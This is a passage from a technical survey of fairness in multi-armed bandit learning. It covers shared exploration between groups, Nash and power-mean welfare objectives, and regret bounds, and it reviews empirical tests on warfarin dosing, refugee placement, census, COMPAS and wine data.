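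Baek and Farias reply that the example depends on a gap that shrinks as the horizon grows. If the gap is fixed and T increases, drivers without a choice keep using both bridges, and the service learns which is better without any regret of order ln T, so the majority can only help. The bound on the price of fairness still holds for simple arms, but it applies to the long run and doesn't rule out harm in the early rounds. For problems where rewards depend on each person's features, Baek and Farias prove the same bound only by assuming that no group loses by pooling.

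The harm also nearly disappears if the options that people face vary enough at random. Raghavan and colleagues study a greedy learner that updates its estimates in batches and always picks the option that looks best. Random variation in the options provides data that would otherwise require deliberate exploration. The minority's regret, averaged over problems drawn from a known distribution, is within logarithmic factors of the best any algorithm could achieve, with or without the majority. Total regret is at most of order T^(1/3), also up to logarithmic factors, so the groups have less of a burden to share.

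### Groups that can watch instead of exploring

The Nash solution also assumes that a group that refuses to cooperate has to learn alone. *Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding* (Jung, Kannan and Lutz, 2018) studies what happens when several agents choose independently among the same arms and one of them, the free rider, can watch the others. If another agent runs UCB, the free rider can pick whichever arm that agent has picked most often, without seeing its rewards. The free rider's regret then stays below a constant that doesn't depend on the horizon T, whereas an agent learning alone has regret of order ln T.

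The free rider picks a wrong arm in round t only if the other agent has picked the best arm in at most half of the rounds so far, which means the other agent has already lost about Δt/2 or more. Under UCB, the probability of such a loss falls faster than 1/t, so the free rider's expected number of wrong picks stays bounded as the number of rounds grows.

Free riding is harder when the agents have different preferences, because a diner who cares about noise can't just follow one who cares about decor. If the free rider knows what the others value and how much they enjoyed each restaurant, it can still keep its regret constant, provided that its own preferences are a weighted combination of theirs and they try every restaurant often enough. Jung and colleagues show that without either kind of information, its regret can be of order ln T again.

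In the clinic, B is effectively a free rider under the policy with the lowest total regret. If B could see A's results without an agreement, its regret without cooperating would be almost zero instead of 39, and it would gain nothing by taking over any of the trials. The division in which B makes a quarter of the trials, and the bound on the price of that division, therefore require a learner that decides for both groups.

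### Minimising the largest regret

Blanchard and Goyal (2025), in *Collaborative Min-Max Regret in Grouped Multi-Armed Bandits*, compare the groups' regrets instead of their gains and minimize the largest regret. In the clinic, each group would lose about 32 over a million rounds under this rule. Total regret would be 17% above the minimum, and the price of fairness, as Baek and Farias measure it, would be 23%, higher than for either rule in the table above.

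Equalizing regret can leave a group worse off than if it learned alone, which the Nash solution never does. If drug 2 had an average benefit of 0.4 instead of 0.5, group A would need more trials to rule out drug 1. Each group would then have a regret of about 44 under equal regret, while group B's would be only 39 if it learned alone.

Blanchard and Goyal study the hardest problems over a finite horizon, in a model where every group picks an arm in every round. Their algorithm, Col-UCB, first has the groups try every arm a number of times proportional to ln T. In each later round it does the following:

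1. For each group, it finds the arms that could still be the best one, given the margins of error. If a group has more than one such arm, these arms are in contention.
2. It assigns trials of the contested arms to the groups so that the arm with the fewest assigned trials gets as many as possible. No group's expected loss from these trials may exceed the current margin of error.
3. Each group makes its assigned trials with the calculated probabilities and otherwise picks the arm that looks best for it.

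For every pattern of shared arms, the largest regret under Col-UCB is within a factor of order ln² T of the best possible guarantee. That guarantee depends heavily on the pattern. The table shows three cases with 190 groups and a million rounds, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Arms available to each group | Largest regret, separate learning | Largest regret, joint learning |
|---|---|---|
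| 2 arms of its own | 1,414 | 1,414 |
| A different pair from the same 20 arms | 1,414 | 1,414 |
| All 20 arms | 4,472 | 324 |

When all G groups can use every arm, learning jointly divides each group's regret by √G. When each group can use only two of the 20 arms, with one group for each pair, 19 groups share each arm, but the regret guarantee is no better than if the groups learned separately. In the hard problem, two arms are nearly tied and the other 18 are much better. Only the group limited to the two worse arms needs to know which of them is better. Another 36 groups could try one of the two, but each trial would add a lot to their regret because their other arm is much better. The group with the worst options therefore does nearly all the exploring, as in Baek and Farias's theorem.

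Sharing exploration lowers the largest regret only when very many groups can help. Suppose N groups could help with each of two arms whose rewards differ by ρ. Telling the arms apart takes about 1/ρ² trials of each, so if the helpers split these trials, each loses about 1/(Nρ²). If nobody helps, the group with the two arms may lose ρT over T rounds. These losses are equal when ρ is about 1/(NT)^(1/3), where each is about T^(2/3)/N^(1/3). This is less than √T only if N is larger than √T. Over a million rounds, each arm would need more than 1,000 helpers for any improvement, and about 8,000 to halve the largest regret.

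## What does it cost to give more weight to the worst-off?

A learner can also be fair without any rule about shares, rates or prices if its objective gives more weight to people who get little. When one decision affects several people at once, such an objective can lower total reward in every round and make learning much slower. When each round serves a different person, always choosing the best arm is still ideal, so any loss of reward comes only from learning.

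### Averages that favour low values

The usual tool is the power mean. For n people with rewards x₁ to xₙ and a power p, it is

M_p = ((x₁^p + … + xₙ^p) / n)^(1/p).

With p = 1, this is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, the n-th root of the product of the rewards, which economists call Nash social welfare. As p falls towards minus infinity, it approaches the smallest reward. The table compares a plan that gives one person 0.9 and another 0.1 with a plan that gives each of them 0.4.

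| Power p | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.4 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (average) | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| −1 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| −2 | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| Minus infinity (minimum) | 0.10 | 0.40 |

For every p below 1, a small transfer from a better-off person to a worse-off one raises the mean. Under the geometric mean, a transfer can still waste too much reward to be worthwhile. For example, raising the poorer person's reward by 10%, from 0.1 to 0.11, increases the mean only if the richer person's reward falls by less than about 9%.

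### One decision for everyone

*Fair Algorithms for Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits* (Hossain, Micha and Shah, 2021) applies this idea to a learner whose every choice affects N people or groups, called agents, as when a company sets one policy for all its employees. Each arm has a separate mean reward for each agent. The learner chooses a probability for each arm, and the fair probabilities maximise the product of the agents' expected rewards. The Nash solution for sharing exploration also maximised a product, but it multiplied the groups' gains from pooling data.

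Their example has ten agents and two arms. Four agents get a reward of 1 from the first arm and 0 from the second, and the other six get the reverse. Always picking the second arm maximizes the total reward but leaves four agents with nothing. Picking the first arm 40% of the time and the second 60% maximizes the product of the agents' expected rewards.

Fairness here lowers the total reward from 6 per round to 4 × 0.4 + 6 × 0.6 = 5.2, or by 13%. If the four agents in the minority each want a different arm, the fair probabilities are 60% for the majority's arm and 10% for each of the others, and the total falls to 4, a loss of 33%. The loss is larger because each minority agent now benefits only 10% of the time. With five equal groups that each want a different arm, there would be no loss, since every policy yields the same total.

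Regret here is the difference between the largest possible product and the learner's product, summed over all rounds. It excludes the population-level cost because the benchmark is the fair policy. Hossain and colleagues prove that regret can be as low as order √T. Their proof uses the fact that a product of numbers between 0 and 1 changes by no more than the sum of the changes in its factors. If the estimate of each agent's mean reward is within e of the true value, the estimate of the product is therefore within Ne.

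Their best algorithm adds a margin of error to the product itself, and they know of no efficient way to find the probabilities that maximise the result. Jones, Nguyễn and Nguyen (2022), in *An Efficient Algorithm for Fair Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandit with Low Regret*, instead add a margin to each agent's average reward and then maximise the product, which standard methods can do quickly. With k arms and ignoring logarithms, their regret is at most of order

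√(NkT) + Nk.

A second algorithm, which is slow to run, has a regret bound of √(kT) + N²k, so the number of agents doesn't affect the leading term. More agents need not make learning harder, because the product of their rewards is tiny whenever many of those rewards are well below 1, and little can be lost in those rounds. In the remaining rounds, most rewards are close to 1, so they vary little and the learner can estimate them precisely.

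Small products also make these bounds hard to interpret. In the example with ten agents, the largest possible product is 0.4⁴ × 0.6⁶, or about 0.0012, so even a learner whose product was zero in every round would have a regret of only about 1,200 over a million rounds. The bound of Jones and colleagues is about 4,500, ignoring constants and logarithms, and it becomes informative only after about 14 million rounds. Researchers still use the product, for example in *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Bandits* (2026), where each arm yields several kinds of reward.

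### What the N-th root does

Zhang, Deo-Campo Vuong and Luo (2024), in *No-Regret Learning for Fair Multi-Agent Social Welfare Optimization*, argue for the geometric mean instead. If every reward doubles, the geometric mean doubles as well, whereas the product of ten rewards rises by a factor of 1,024. When mean rewards are fixed, both measures have the same best policy. But the regret for the geometric mean is much higher, at most of order

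k^(2/N) × T^((N−1)/N),

ignoring logarithms and a smaller term. They also prove a lower bound with the same power of T, for long horizons and when N is at least ln k.

The N-th root causes this by magnifying small differences near zero. Suppose nine of ten agents always get a reward of 1 and the tenth has an expected reward of either zero or one in a million. The product of the expected rewards differs by only a millionth, but the geometric mean rises from 0 to 0.25.

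The rate follows from how well a learner can detect rare rewards. After n trials of an arm, the learner can easily miss a reward that occurs once in n trials. The N-th root turns this error of 1/n into 1/n^(1/N), and summing these errors over T rounds gives order T^((N−1)/N). The table leaves out constants, logarithms and any factors that depend on k or N.

| Agents | Power of T | Regret over a million rounds | Rounds until regret per round is 0.01 |
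|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 4 | 3/4 | 31,623 | 100 million |
| 10 | 9/10 | 251,189 | 10²⁰ |

Regret for the product grows as √T for any number of agents. The table is more reliable for growth in T than for comparisons between rows, because the lower bound contains a factor of (ln k)³/N³. Zhang and colleagues leave open how regret depends on N and k.

The algorithm is again a form of UCB. Its margin of error shrinks when an arm's average reward for an agent is close to zero, since rewards that are nearly always zero vary little. With the usual margin of order 1/√n, the same analysis would give a larger regret bound of T^((2N−1)/(2N)), or about 501,000 instead of 251,000 for ten agents.

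In the hard problem behind the lower bound, all agents but one get 1 from every arm. The remaining agent gets nothing from k − 1 of the arms and has an expected reward of k/T from the last. With ten agents, ten arms and a million rounds, this is one reward per 100,000 trials. A learner that picks arms uniformly at random throughout can expect a single success, so no learner can reliably find the good arm in time. Random picking produces a geometric mean of 0.251 per round, compared with 0.316 for the best arm, so the regret over the whole run is about 65,000. In ordinary reward, the total loss is nine units, because the tenth agent gets 1 over the run instead of 10 and nobody else loses anything.

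Learning is much easier if every arm gives every agent at least some fixed minimum reward. Taking the root then magnifies errors by only a bounded factor, so the reasoning used for the product again gives regret of order √T.

### Rewards that change from round to round

These results assume that each agent's mean reward from an arm stays the same. Zhang and colleagues prove that regret can grow in proportion to T if rewards can change arbitrarily and the learner sees only the results of the arm it picked. This holds for both the product and the geometric mean.

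Their example for the geometric mean has two agents and two arms. The second agent always gets 1. The first gets 0 or 1, and the table shows two possible patterns.

| Arms that would pay the first agent | Pattern 1 | Pattern 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 40% | 30% |
| Only the second | 20% | 30% |
| Only the first | 10% | 20% |
| Both | 30% | 20% |

Under both patterns, the first arm gives a reward 40% of the time and the second 50%. The learner tries only one arm per round, so its results can't show which pattern it faces. But regret now depends on the geometric mean of each round's actual rewards, so it depends on how often both arms would have given a reward in the same round. The best policy picks the first arm 20% of the time under pattern 1 and 31% under pattern 2. Using the best policy for the wrong pattern adds 0.002 to 0.003 to regret per round, however long the learner continues.

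If the learner sees after each round the reward every arm would have given every agent, regret falls to order √(kT ln T), even when rewards change arbitrarily. This bound does not depend on the number of agents, and it holds for any concave measure of welfare that never falls when an agent's reward rises. The algorithm adds a penalty that grows without limit as an arm's probability approaches zero, which keeps the probabilities stable where the geometric mean is steep. If at least one agent in each round gets the same reward from every arm, regret grows only logarithmically with T.

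### People served early and people served late

In a clinical trial, each round treats a different patient. Ordinary regret can be low even if the first patients get useless drugs, because there are so many later ones. Barman, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness and Welfare Quantification for Regret in Multi-Armed Bandits*, therefore apply the geometric mean to the patients. Let m_t be the expected benefit of patient t before the trial begins, and μ* the mean benefit of the best drug. Their measure is

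Nash regret = μ* − (m₁ × m₂ × … × m_T)^(1/T).

Regret here is per round, not cumulative as in earlier sections. Always choosing the best drug maximises both the geometric mean and the average, so fairness does not lower the average outcome across the population.

Suppose only one of ten drugs works, with a mean benefit of 0.8. The first 1% of patients each get one of the ten drugs at random, for an expected benefit of 0.08, and all later patients get the drug that works. The next table shows how this trial scores under different powers.

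| Power p | Welfare | Regret per round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.793 | 0.007 |
| 0 | 0.782 | 0.018 |
| −1 | 0.734 | 0.066 |
| −2 | 0.567 | 0.233 |
| Minus infinity | 0.080 | 0.720 |

The regret rises a hundredfold from the first row to the last, although the patients get exactly the same treatment.

UCB can have high Nash regret because it begins by trying every arm once in a fixed order. Suppose a trial has T patients and two arms, one that always yields 1 and one with a mean of (1/(2e))^T, which is practically zero. One patient is certain to get the second arm, which reduces the geometric mean of all T patients' expected benefits to at most 1/(2e), or about 0.18. If a coin toss chose the arm instead, that patient's expected benefit would be at least one half, which hardly lowers the geometric mean over a long trial.

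Barman and colleagues' algorithm therefore begins by choosing arms uniformly at random for 16√(kT ln T / ln k) rounds. It then picks the arm with the highest score, as UCB does, but uses a narrower margin of error for arms with low average rewards. A refined version has Nash regret of at most order √(k ln T / T). Nash regret can't be lower than ordinary regret per round, whose minimax rate is √(k/T), so this is the best possible rate up to a logarithmic factor. *Improved Algorithms for Nash Welfare in Linear Bandits* (2026) extends the approach to rewards that are linear in an arm's features.

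A patient who is randomly assigned a useless drug still counts here as having had a fair chance. *Nash Social Welfare for Multi Armed Bandits* (Ghosh, 2026) instead takes the geometric mean of the mean benefits of the drugs patients actually receive. The regret rate is still √(k/T) up to logarithms, but only if every drug has a mean benefit above zero, because one patient who gets a useless drug would reduce the geometric mean for the whole trial to zero. The size of the smallest mean matters little, since it appears only as a logarithm in a lower-order term.

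### Powers below zero

Drawing lots lowers the geometric mean only slightly because the loss depends on the logarithm of the number of arms. If there are k arms and a share s of patients get 1/k of the best expected benefit, the geometric mean is multiplied by k^(−s). In a power mean with exponent −q, where q is above zero, each of these patients counts k^q times as much as a patient with the best arm. With ten arms and q = 2, one such patient counts as much as a hundred patients with the best arm.

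*p-Mean Regret for Stochastic Bandits* (2024) introduced this family of measures to bandits. Its algorithm also draws lots first and then runs UCB, but the analysis requires every arm to have a certain minimum mean reward. For ten arms and a million rounds this minimum is above 10, although rewards can be at most 1. Sarkar, Pandey and Chowdhury (2025), in *Revisiting Social Welfare in Bandits*, remove this condition and require only that no mean reward is negative. Their algorithm, Welfarist-UCB, draws lots until the data show that some arm is clearly better than zero, and then runs UCB. Its regret per round is at most of order

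σ k^((q+1)/2) / √T,

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, leaving out logarithms and a factor that depends on q.

This rate follows from the length of the lottery. Suppose one arm has mean μ and all others have mean zero. It takes about σ²/μ² trials to tell whether an arm is the good one, so the lottery lasts about kσ²/μ² rounds. Each round counts k^q times, for a total of k^(q+1)σ²/μ². Dividing by T and multiplying by μ gives a regret of about k^(q+1)σ²/(μT). Regret also cannot exceed μ, so it is largest when this estimate equals μ, which happens when μ is σk^((q+1)/2)/√T.

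### Why drawing lots is wasteful

A learner can do better than a lottery by testing the arms one at a time in random order. About σ²/μ² rounds are enough to determine whether the first arm is the good one, and if it is, the learner can keep using it. While the learner tests the r-th arm, the patient gets the good arm with probability r/k, because the good arm may be the one being tested or one already found. With a lottery, the probability stays at 1/k until the learner has tested all the arms.

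For 16 arms and q = 2, the lottery lasts 16 periods of σ²/μ² rounds, and each round counts 16² = 256 times, for a total weight of 4,096 periods. When the learner tests one arm at a time, each round in the r-th period counts (16/r)² times, and the total is about 406. The first few periods account for most of that total. In general, with k arms and q above 1, the total is of order k^q when testing one arm at a time, compared with k^(q+1) for the lottery.

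In *Price of Fairness in Bandits*, Sarkar and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this order when there are at least eight arms. They use the same problem with one good arm. At first the learner picks it with a probability of only about 1/k. Results from the other arms have the same distribution whichever arm is good, so the information the learner gains per round is at most μ²/(2σ²) times the probability of picking the good arm. While this probability is low, information comes in slowly, and without more information the learner can't raise it. The rounds with a chance near 1/k therefore last at least about σ²/μ², and each counts about k^q times. The smallest guaranteed regret per round is then of order

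σ √(k^max(1,q) / T).

For q up to 1, the rate is still the ordinary √(k/T). The table gives the rates for 16 arms and a million rounds, with σ = 1 and ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

| q | Ordinary regret per round | Smallest fair regret | Welfarist-UCB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.016 | 0.064 |
| 3 | 0.004 | 0.064 | 0.256 |

The bound for Welfarist-UCB is four times the smallest fair regret in every row. With q = 2, a learner would need 16 million rounds to reduce the smallest fair regret to 0.004.

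### Pairing risky picks with a safe arm

Testing the arms one at a time works as described only if the learner knows μ and σ and all other arms are worthless. The algorithm of Sarkar and colleagues, UCB-HARE, needs to know only σ. It works as follows:

1. It puts the arms in random order and divides the rounds into pairs.
2. In one round of each pair, it tries an arm from a fixed schedule in which the r-th arm appears in proportion to 1/r.
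3. In the other round, it picks a safe arm, called the anchor. This is the arm with the highest lower confidence bound, provided that the bound is above zero. If there is no such arm yet, it tries the scheduled arm again.
4. Once it has an anchor and enough trials of every arm, it switches to UCB for the remaining rounds.

To make the schedule, the algorithm counts 1, 2, 3 and so on, and lists each number's divisors that are no larger than k. For five arms, the schedule begins 1; 1, 2; 1, 3; 1, 2, 4; 1, 5. The first arms in the order quickly get enough trials to be judged, and the others follow gradually.

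A coin toss decides which round of each pair is the risky one, so each patient has an even chance of getting the anchor and an expected benefit of at least half the anchor's mean. The anchor may not be the best arm, but once the best arm has been tried enough times, any anchor's mean is, with high probability, at least three quarters of the best arm's. The regret matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors, apart from a term that shrinks as 1/T.

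One simulated run had 200 arms, five with means between 200 and 1,000 and the rest with a mean of 10. Welfarist-UCB had an expected reward of about 25 per round during its lottery, while UCB-HARE's reward rose in steps as it found better anchors. In other simulations, the two algorithms had similar regret at q = 1, and UCB-HARE's advantage was larger at q = 2 and q = 5. At q = 10 and q = 20, both algorithms' regret levelled off because the worst round dominated the measure.

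The guarantee still requires long horizons. With 16 arms and a best mean equal to σ, the proof bounds the first phase at about 4 million rounds, so a run of a million rounds isn't guaranteed to reach the UCB phase.

### How much ordinary reward is lost

The higher regret rates for q above 1 apply to the stricter measure, not to ordinary reward. A power mean with p below 1 never exceeds the ordinary average, so a bound on fair regret also bounds ordinary regret, but the ordinary loss can be much smaller. In the example with one good arm among 16, testing one arm at a time instead of using a lottery halves the ordinary reward lost during the search, while the loss measured by the power mean with p = −2 falls by a factor of ten.

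UCB-HARE's ordinary regret has the usual order because its first phase is limited in length. Ignoring logarithms, that phase lasts at most about kσ²/μ*² rounds, and each round adds at most μ* to the regret. The phase's regret is therefore at most about kσ²/μ*, and it can never exceed μ*T. The smaller of these two bounds is at most σ√(kT), and the UCB phase adds no more than the same order. Up to constants and logarithms, the fairer objective thus does not worsen the minimax rate of ordinary regret, even for q above 1.

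On easier problems, the added ordinary regret depends on how the algorithm decides when to stop choosing arms at random. Suppose the best of ten arms has a mean of 0.8 and the other nine have a mean of 0.5, with rewards between 0 and 1. UCB's regret over a million rounds is guaranteed to be at most about 3,300. The first algorithm of Barman and colleagues chooses at random for about 124,000 rounds, however clear the data are, and incurs regret of about 33,000 in that phase. Welfarist-UCB, set for Nash regret, stops choosing at random after about 15,000 rounds if the observed averages match the true means, and incurs about 4,000. The length of the fixed random phase grows roughly as √T, where T is the number of rounds, while the length of the adaptive phase grows only as ln T, as UCB's regret does.

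When one decision serves everyone, the error can go the other way. In the example with ten agents, a learner that always uses the fair probabilities has no regret when measured by the product or the geometric mean, but its total reward is 800,000 below the maximum after a million rounds. *Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandits with Minimum Reward Guarantee Fairness* (2025) maximises total reward subject to a guaranteed minimum for each agent, and reports lost total reward and unfairness as separate regrets. The regret for lost reward is measured against the best fair policy, so it can be negative, as it can under a quota.

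## How large is the cost on real data?

Researchers who have run fair algorithms on real records have mostly found small losses of reward. Three of the six studies below report the loss in numbers, and it ranges from less than 1% to about 6%. However, the percentages measure different things: lost employment, wrong predictions or a smaller gain from pooling data. All six studies run the algorithms on existing records rather than in field trials, and in most of them a model or a formula supplies the rewards.

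### Sharing the trials of a drug dose

Baek and Farias tested their method of sharing exploration on the records of about 5,700 patients from nine countries who took the blood thinner warfarin. Doctors had found the right dose for each patient by trial and error. The learner chooses among three dose levels (below 3 mg a day, 3 to 7 mg, and above 7 mg) and receives a reward of 1 if the level is right for the patient and 0 otherwise. Its inputs are five features of the patient (age, weight, use of a certain other drug and two gene variants), each reduced to two values.

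Baek and Farias fitted a linear model of these rewards to the whole dataset and assumed it was correct. They calculated each group's long-run regret from the model, without simulating a sequence of patients, so the study has no horizon. Multiplying a figure in the table by ln T gives the approximate number of extra wrong doses among T patients.

| Group | Separate learning | Lowest total regret | Nash solution |
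|---|---|---|---|
| Race A | 25.6 | 1.9 | 0.0 |
| Race B | 74.8 | 5.6 | 25.4 |
| Race C | 78.6 | 71.1 | 54.0 |
| All races | 179.1 | 78.6 | 79.4 |
| Under 70 | 164.7 | 151.6 | 149.3 |
| 70 and over | 78.0 | 23.2 | 29.3 |
| Both age groups | 242.8 | 174.8 | 178.7 |

For race, the Nash solution gives up 0.8% of the gain from pooling data and raises total regret by 1%. Among a million patients, that means about 11 more wrong doses. In return, group C's gain more than triples, from 7.6 to 24.6, while group B's falls from 69.2 to 49.4. For age, the Nash solution gives up 5.7% of the gain, or about 54 more wrong doses per million patients. The patients under 70 benefit, but their gain rises only from 13.1 to 15.4. (The paper's text names group B and the older patients as the ones who benefit, which contradicts its own table.)

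Pooling removes 56% of the regret when the groups are races and 28% when they are age groups. Baek and Farias explain that race is not one of the features, so patients of different races can have identical profiles, and a dose tried on one directly informs the treatment of the others. Age is a feature, so the two age groups never share a profile and learn from each other only through the common model. A drawback of dividing the trials fairly between races is that two patients with the same profile can get different doses because of their race.

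The added regret for race and the added regret for age are not strictly comparable. The policy with the lowest total regret ignores groups, so its total should be the same for both, but it is 78.6 for race and 174.8 for age. The two calculations must have used different features or different patients. The long-run figures also probably don't apply to a trial as small as the dataset. With 5,700 patients and separate learning for each age group, they imply about 2,100 extra wrong doses, more than one for every three patients.

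### Finding places for refugees

Once a clinic knows the right dose for each patient, it can give it to all of them. A resettlement agency can't send everyone to their best location, because each location has a limited number of places. Fairness between groups can therefore lower total employment even when the agency knows everyone's job prospects.

Freund, Lykouris and colleagues (2023) studied this problem in *Group fairness in dynamic refugee assignment*, using data from partner organisations in the United States and the Netherlands. Models trained on earlier arrivals predict each newcomer's chance of finding work in each location. Freund and colleagues treat these predictions as correct, so their algorithms don't explore to learn rewards. This is an online allocation problem in which the only uncertainty is who will arrive next.

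The groups are defined by age or education in the Netherlands and by country of origin in the United States. Each group must reach a minimum average chance of employment, which the agency can set in three ways. It can raise the lowest group average as far as possible, guarantee each group the average it would have under random assignment, or guarantee each group the average it could achieve with a share of the places proportional to its size.

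The basic algorithm estimates how valuable a place in each location is likely to be to later arrivals. It sends each newcomer to the location where their predicted chance of work exceeds that value by the most. A fair version gives extra weight to the job chances of groups that would otherwise miss their minimum. Another version also reserves some places for groups that are falling behind.

The table gives total predicted employment as a share of the most a planner could achieve with no fairness rule and full knowledge of all arrivals. The figures are averages over 50 sequences of arrivals resampled from the records, and the ranges cover the three ways of setting the minimum.

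| Policy | Netherlands, by age | Netherlands, by education | US, by country of origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | 46% | 46% | 67% |
| Prices, no fairness rule | 98% | 98% | 99% |
| Prices with group weights | 96–98% | 98% | 98–99% |
| Group weights and reserved places | 95–98% | 97–98% | 97–99% |
| Fair planner who knows all arrivals | 97–100% | 99–100% | 99–100% |

The fair algorithms lose between 1% and 5%, but only part of this loss comes from the fairness rule. For Dutch age groups, the largest loss is 5%. A fair planner who knew all the arrivals would lose 3%, which is the population-level cost. The other 2 points come from not knowing who will arrive, and the algorithm without a fairness rule also loses 2 points for that reason. The fair algorithms lose at most 3 percentage points more than that algorithm in any of these settings.

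Freund and colleagues measure fairness by dividing what a group gets by its minimum. Without a fairness rule, this ratio fell below 0.5 in several settings. With group weights, it was at least 0.91 in the Netherlands. Some countries of origin in the US data had fewer than ten arrivals, and group weights alone did not reliably protect groups this small. With reserved places, the ratio was at least 0.92 in the US data, although large groups missed their minimum slightly more often.

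An example from the paper helps explain why fairness lowers employment so little. Suppose someone from group A has a 70% chance of finding work in one location and 40% in another, and someone from group B has 68% and 39%. If A gets the better location, the two can expect 1.09 jobs between them. If B gets it, they can expect 1.08. The swap lowers expected employment by less than 1% but raises B's chance from 39% to 68%. Fairness lowers employment more when the groups' prospects differ more. If A's chances were 90% and 70% and B's were 20% and 10%, the same swap would lower expected employment by 10% and raise B's chance by only 10 percentage points.

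The study comes closer to practice than the other five. By 2023, Switzerland and the United States were already using earlier algorithms of this kind, without group fairness. Freund and colleagues developed theirs for GeoMatch, a Stanford University tool that recommends locations to case workers, who make the final decision. But their results are still predictions. The same model chooses locations and measures employment, so the results can't show how many jobs would actually be lost under a fair assignment.

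### Similar chances on census and job records

Xue and colleagues tested their rule that similar people should get similar chances on two datasets, without dividing people into groups. Adult contains 43,303 census records, and the learner predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Jobs contains 73,462 records of job applicants, and the learner predicts whether the person is employed. Each correct prediction gives a reward of 1. They compressed the 11 or 12 recorded features into three, scaled between 0 and 1, and ran the learner 50 times for each setting.

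The strictest rule tested (L = 0.25) limits the difference between two people's chances of a positive prediction to at most 75 percentage points, even if they are as dissimilar as possible. The loosest (L = 4) allows people only 0.25 apart to get opposite predictions with certainty.

After 32,768 rounds, accuracy was lower under the stricter fairness rule than under the looser one, at 74.31% versus 76.76% on Adult and 54.01% versus 57.47% on Jobs. The stricter rule led to about 800 more wrong predictions on Adult and 1,130 more on Jobs, or 3% and 6% of the number correct under the looser rule. Because the looser rule also constrains the learner, accuracy could fall further when compared with a learner that has no fairness rule. The learner obeys the rule in every round by design, and the study does not measure whether people benefit from it.

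The total loss includes both the population-level loss and the loss from learning, and we can't separate them from the data because the best fair policy is unknown. Accuracy rose with the horizon, but this is only weak evidence of learning because the learner starts by choosing at random, and this phase takes up a smaller share of longer runs. The share falls from 18% in the shortest run (186 of 1,024 rounds) to 4% in the longest (1,244 of 32,768). On Adult, that drop would raise average accuracy by nearly four percentage points even if the later predictions were no better.

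The set-up also makes learning easier than it would be for a lender, who sees no outcome for refused applicants. Here the learner can infer the true answer from the reward after either prediction, because the only possible answers are "yes" and "no".

### When income or a risk score stands for merit

Grazzi and colleagues used US census data to simulate an employer who hires one candidate per round. In one simulation, the employer chooses between a man and a woman, drawn from pools of 500,000 men and 500,000 women. In the other, the employer chooses among ten candidates drawn at random from the six largest ethnic groups. The true rewards come from a linear model of income. The fair algorithm picks the candidate who ranks highest within their own group. The paper mainly compares it with a greedy algorithm that picks the candidate with the highest predicted income.

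In both simulations, the fair algorithm had the lowest fair regret of any method that had to learn everything from data. In the simulation with six ethnic groups, it hired about the same percentage of each group's candidates, while the greedy algorithm and a UCB method hired smaller percentages from four of the groups. The fair algorithm's ordinary regret was lower than that of drawing lots. But in the simulation with men and women, the greedy algorithm had the lowest ordinary regret after the first 1,000 rounds. Grazzi and colleagues plot both kinds of regret but give no totals, so the exact income lost per hire is unknown.

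Drawing lots is a weak baseline, especially with many candidates. A randomly chosen candidate has an average rank of 0.5, while the best of ten averages 10/11. Drawing lots therefore has a fair regret of about 0.41 per round with ten candidates, compared with 0.17 with two.

Grazzi and colleagues also tested versions of the fair algorithm that were given some of the information it normally has to learn. Giving it the relationship between features and income reduced fair regret more than giving it the distribution of income within each group. An ordinary learner also has to learn the effect of the features, so in these data, learning the group distributions, the extra task created by the fairness rule, seems to be the smaller part of the problem.

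Schumann and colleagues also used income as a reward. Their correction for biased scores assumes that groups are equally good on average. They tested it on household incomes in the Philippines, with five age bands each for households headed by men and by women. They also tested it on COMPAS, a set of US records with scores for the risk of reoffending, with three age bands each for African Americans and for everyone else. In each round, the learner is given one random person from each band, picks one of them, and earns that person's household income or risk score.

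After an initial period, the algorithm picked from each of the two groups about half the time, in line with each group's share of the arms. Schumann and colleagues call the extra regret, measured in recorded reward, small relative to the change in how often each group was picked. But this compares income or score points with percentages, and they give no figures. Choosing a group at random led to a much larger loss.

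Whether the loss is real depends on the dataset. Schumann and colleagues suggest that households headed by women have higher incomes in the Philippines because many women work abroad. If so, both the income difference and the loss are real. For COMPAS, they cite a ProPublica investigation that found bias in African Americans' scores, so part of the recorded loss may not be real.

### Real wines with invented profits

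Zhang and Wang combined real features with artificial rewards. Their data cover 6,497 wines, each with 11 measured chemical properties and a quality score, q, from 0 to 10. A platform assigns each wine to an economy, a mid-range or a premium agent. It may favour one agent over another only if that agent earns more from the wine. The profits are

economy = 2 / (1 + e^(q−6)),

premium = 2 / (1 + e^(6−q)),

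mid-range = economy × premium.

The platform sees each wine's chemical properties but not its score. Zhang and Wang ran each algorithm on ten random orderings of the wines. The fair algorithms made far fewer unfair decisions than standard learning algorithms and had competitive regret, though the paper again reports these results only as curves. When an attacker falsified the profits of the economy and premium agents, regret and unfairness both rose substantially, except in versions of the fair algorithms designed to withstand manipulation.

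The formulas make this a poor test of the theory. The theory for linear rewards assumes that every arm is clearly the best in some contexts, but the mid-range agent is never the only best choice. The economy and premium profits always add up to 2, so at least one of them is 1 or more, while the mid-range profit, which is their product, never exceeds 1. For a wine with a score of 6, all three agents earn exactly 1, so favouring one adds no regret. The fairness rule would require giving them equal chances, but favouring one is not recorded as a violation, because the count of unfair decisions leaves out differences in profit below 0.01.

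### Too little variation to test the rates

None of the six studies varies the horizon or the number of groups in a way that could confirm the theoretical rates. Baek and Farias assume that regret grows as ln T and calculate only its coefficient. Xue and colleagues use six horizons, the longest 32 times the shortest, but measure accuracy instead of regret. Their experiments also use three features, a case in which their theory predicts regret growth of order √T with or without the fairness rule. The experiments therefore could not show the faster growth predicted for four or more features.

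The wine data cover too few rounds to show whether regret grows as ln T, the rate without the fairness rule, or as ln² T, the rate with it. Between round 1,000 and round 6,497, ln T grows by 27% and ln² T by 62%. Regret from the early rounds, which the theory leaves out, could easily hide that difference.

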